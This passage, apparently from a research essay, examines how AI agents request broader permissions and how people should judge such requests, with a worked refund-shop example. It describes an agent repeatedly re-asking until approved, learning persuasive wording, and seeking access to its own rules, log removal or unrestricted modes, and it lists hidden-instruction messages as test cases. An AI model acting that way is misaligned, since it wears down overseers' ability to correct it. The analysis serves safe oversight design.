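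A more basic flaw in measuring agreement with human approvers is that an agent can score well because the approvers miss its dangerous requests. Suppose they refuse only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and approve everything harmless. An agent whose requests were dangerous half the time would average 3.4 refusals in 50, or 93% agreement, and would usually pass. Even if all 50 requests were dangerous, its agreement would average 86%, only just short of passing.

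This makes the usual argument for promotion circular. The user approves nearly everything, so the prompts seem pointless, and those approvals are then used as evidence that the agent no longer needs to ask. If the user stopped reading the prompts months ago, the record reflects the user's habits and is very weak evidence about the agent. Weber and Taneja see the same weakness in correction rates. Baqar and colleagues also call for expert review and automated testing, which would help if the experts judged each case before seeing what the agent did.

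An agent with a clean and accurate record on small tasks may still do badly on larger ones. An agent that has corrected 1,000 spelling mistakes has never had to decide whether to delete a customer's data. Larger tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong and may offer shortcuts that small ones don't. Once people stop checking the agent's work, outsiders may also start sending it requests that they wouldn't have tried on a person.

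### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to draft refunds, and an employee approves each one. The agent proposes issuing refunds of up to $50 without approval. The shop makes about 20 such refunds a day. The figures in this example are invented.

The software saves the request for a weekly meeting instead of sending it to the employee who is working through today's refunds. It also writes the text itself: "Allow refunds of up to $50 without approval? This would newly permit repeated refunds to one customer, refunds without a returned item, and refunds to a different card." The manager immediately sees that allowing refunds to a different card is unnecessary and amends the proposal. Someone in finance, who isn't judged on how quickly customers get an answer, must also agree.

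| Term | What the shop grants |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Up to $50 per refund, one per order, to the original card only, and no more than $750 a day in total |
| Evidence | 600 past cases of this size, judged again by an employee who sees neither the agent's draft nor the original decision |
| Test cases | Duplicate claims, a $90 claim split in two, and customer messages with hidden instructions, all run in a copy of the payment system |
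| Expiry | After 60 days, or sooner if the model, its instructions or the refund policy changes |
| Withdrawal | Immediately after any payment outside the scope, or after two wrong refunds in a weekly sample of 50 |

If the agent made no harmful error in the 600 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.5%. The grant would cover about 1,200 refunds in 60 days. At a 0.5% error rate, roughly six would be wrong and the shop would lose at most $300. Approving all 1,200 by hand at a minute each would take 20 hours. The grant looks worthwhile on these figures.

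But the 600 cases come from a time when customers expected a person to check their claims. If customers learn that small claims go through unchecked, the error rate could rise sharply. The daily limit would then cap the shop's losses before the next weekly check at 7 × $750, or $5,250. A shop that couldn't afford to lose that much should set a lower limit, however good the agent's record is.

The withdrawal rule would catch a serious decline quickly. If 10% of refunds became wrong, a sample of 50 would contain at least two of them about 97% of the time. If the rate stayed at 0.5%, the rule would suspend the agent by mistake in about one week in 40. A suspension only returns it to drafting, so some false alarms are tolerable.

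The manager's judgement also needs testing. Over the year, the shop could slip a few excessive proposals into the weekly meetings, such as letting the agent give loyal customers refunds of any size. The renewal review should start around day 45, well before the old workload is due to return. If the agent then asks for a $500 limit, its record on small refunds shouldn't count for much. The shop would need evidence from claims of that size, which may involve different products and more determined fraud.

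### Should agents be allowed to ask at all?

It would be simpler to forbid agents from requesting more authority than to build all these safeguards around their requests. An agent that can ask can repeat a refused request until somebody approves it. It may also learn during training which timing and wording work best, which it would have no reason to learn if it couldn't ask.

Banning an agent from proposing more authority for itself need not lose useful information, because the software around the agent already records which commands repeatedly trigger a permission prompt. The user or an administrator could read that list and write the rules. People could still change the agent's authority, without its involvement. For a company with staff to do this work, the case for a ban is strong.

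The usual reply is that people get around limits they can't easily revise. Wang and colleagues describe agents with closed defaults as safe but obstructive. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. A user who bypasses permissions loses every check, including those that would have stopped the worst actions, which is much more dangerous than having a rule that is slightly too broad.

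That reply works well against limits that nobody can revise. It is weaker against a ban on proposals from the agent, since users could still write rules themselves, but many would find that hard and might choose rules as broad as the ones agents suggest. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode even though the program offers to save rules, so proposals don't keep everyone away from unrestricted modes. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing the offers would lead more people to use those modes.

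For now, a partial ban seems the most sensible policy. An agent should never be able to propose access to its own rules, the removal of its logs or a switch to an unrestricted mode, because approving one of these by mistake could disable the means of correcting the mistake. It could still propose narrow, temporary grants whose effects people can reverse, provided people wait until the current task is over to decide.
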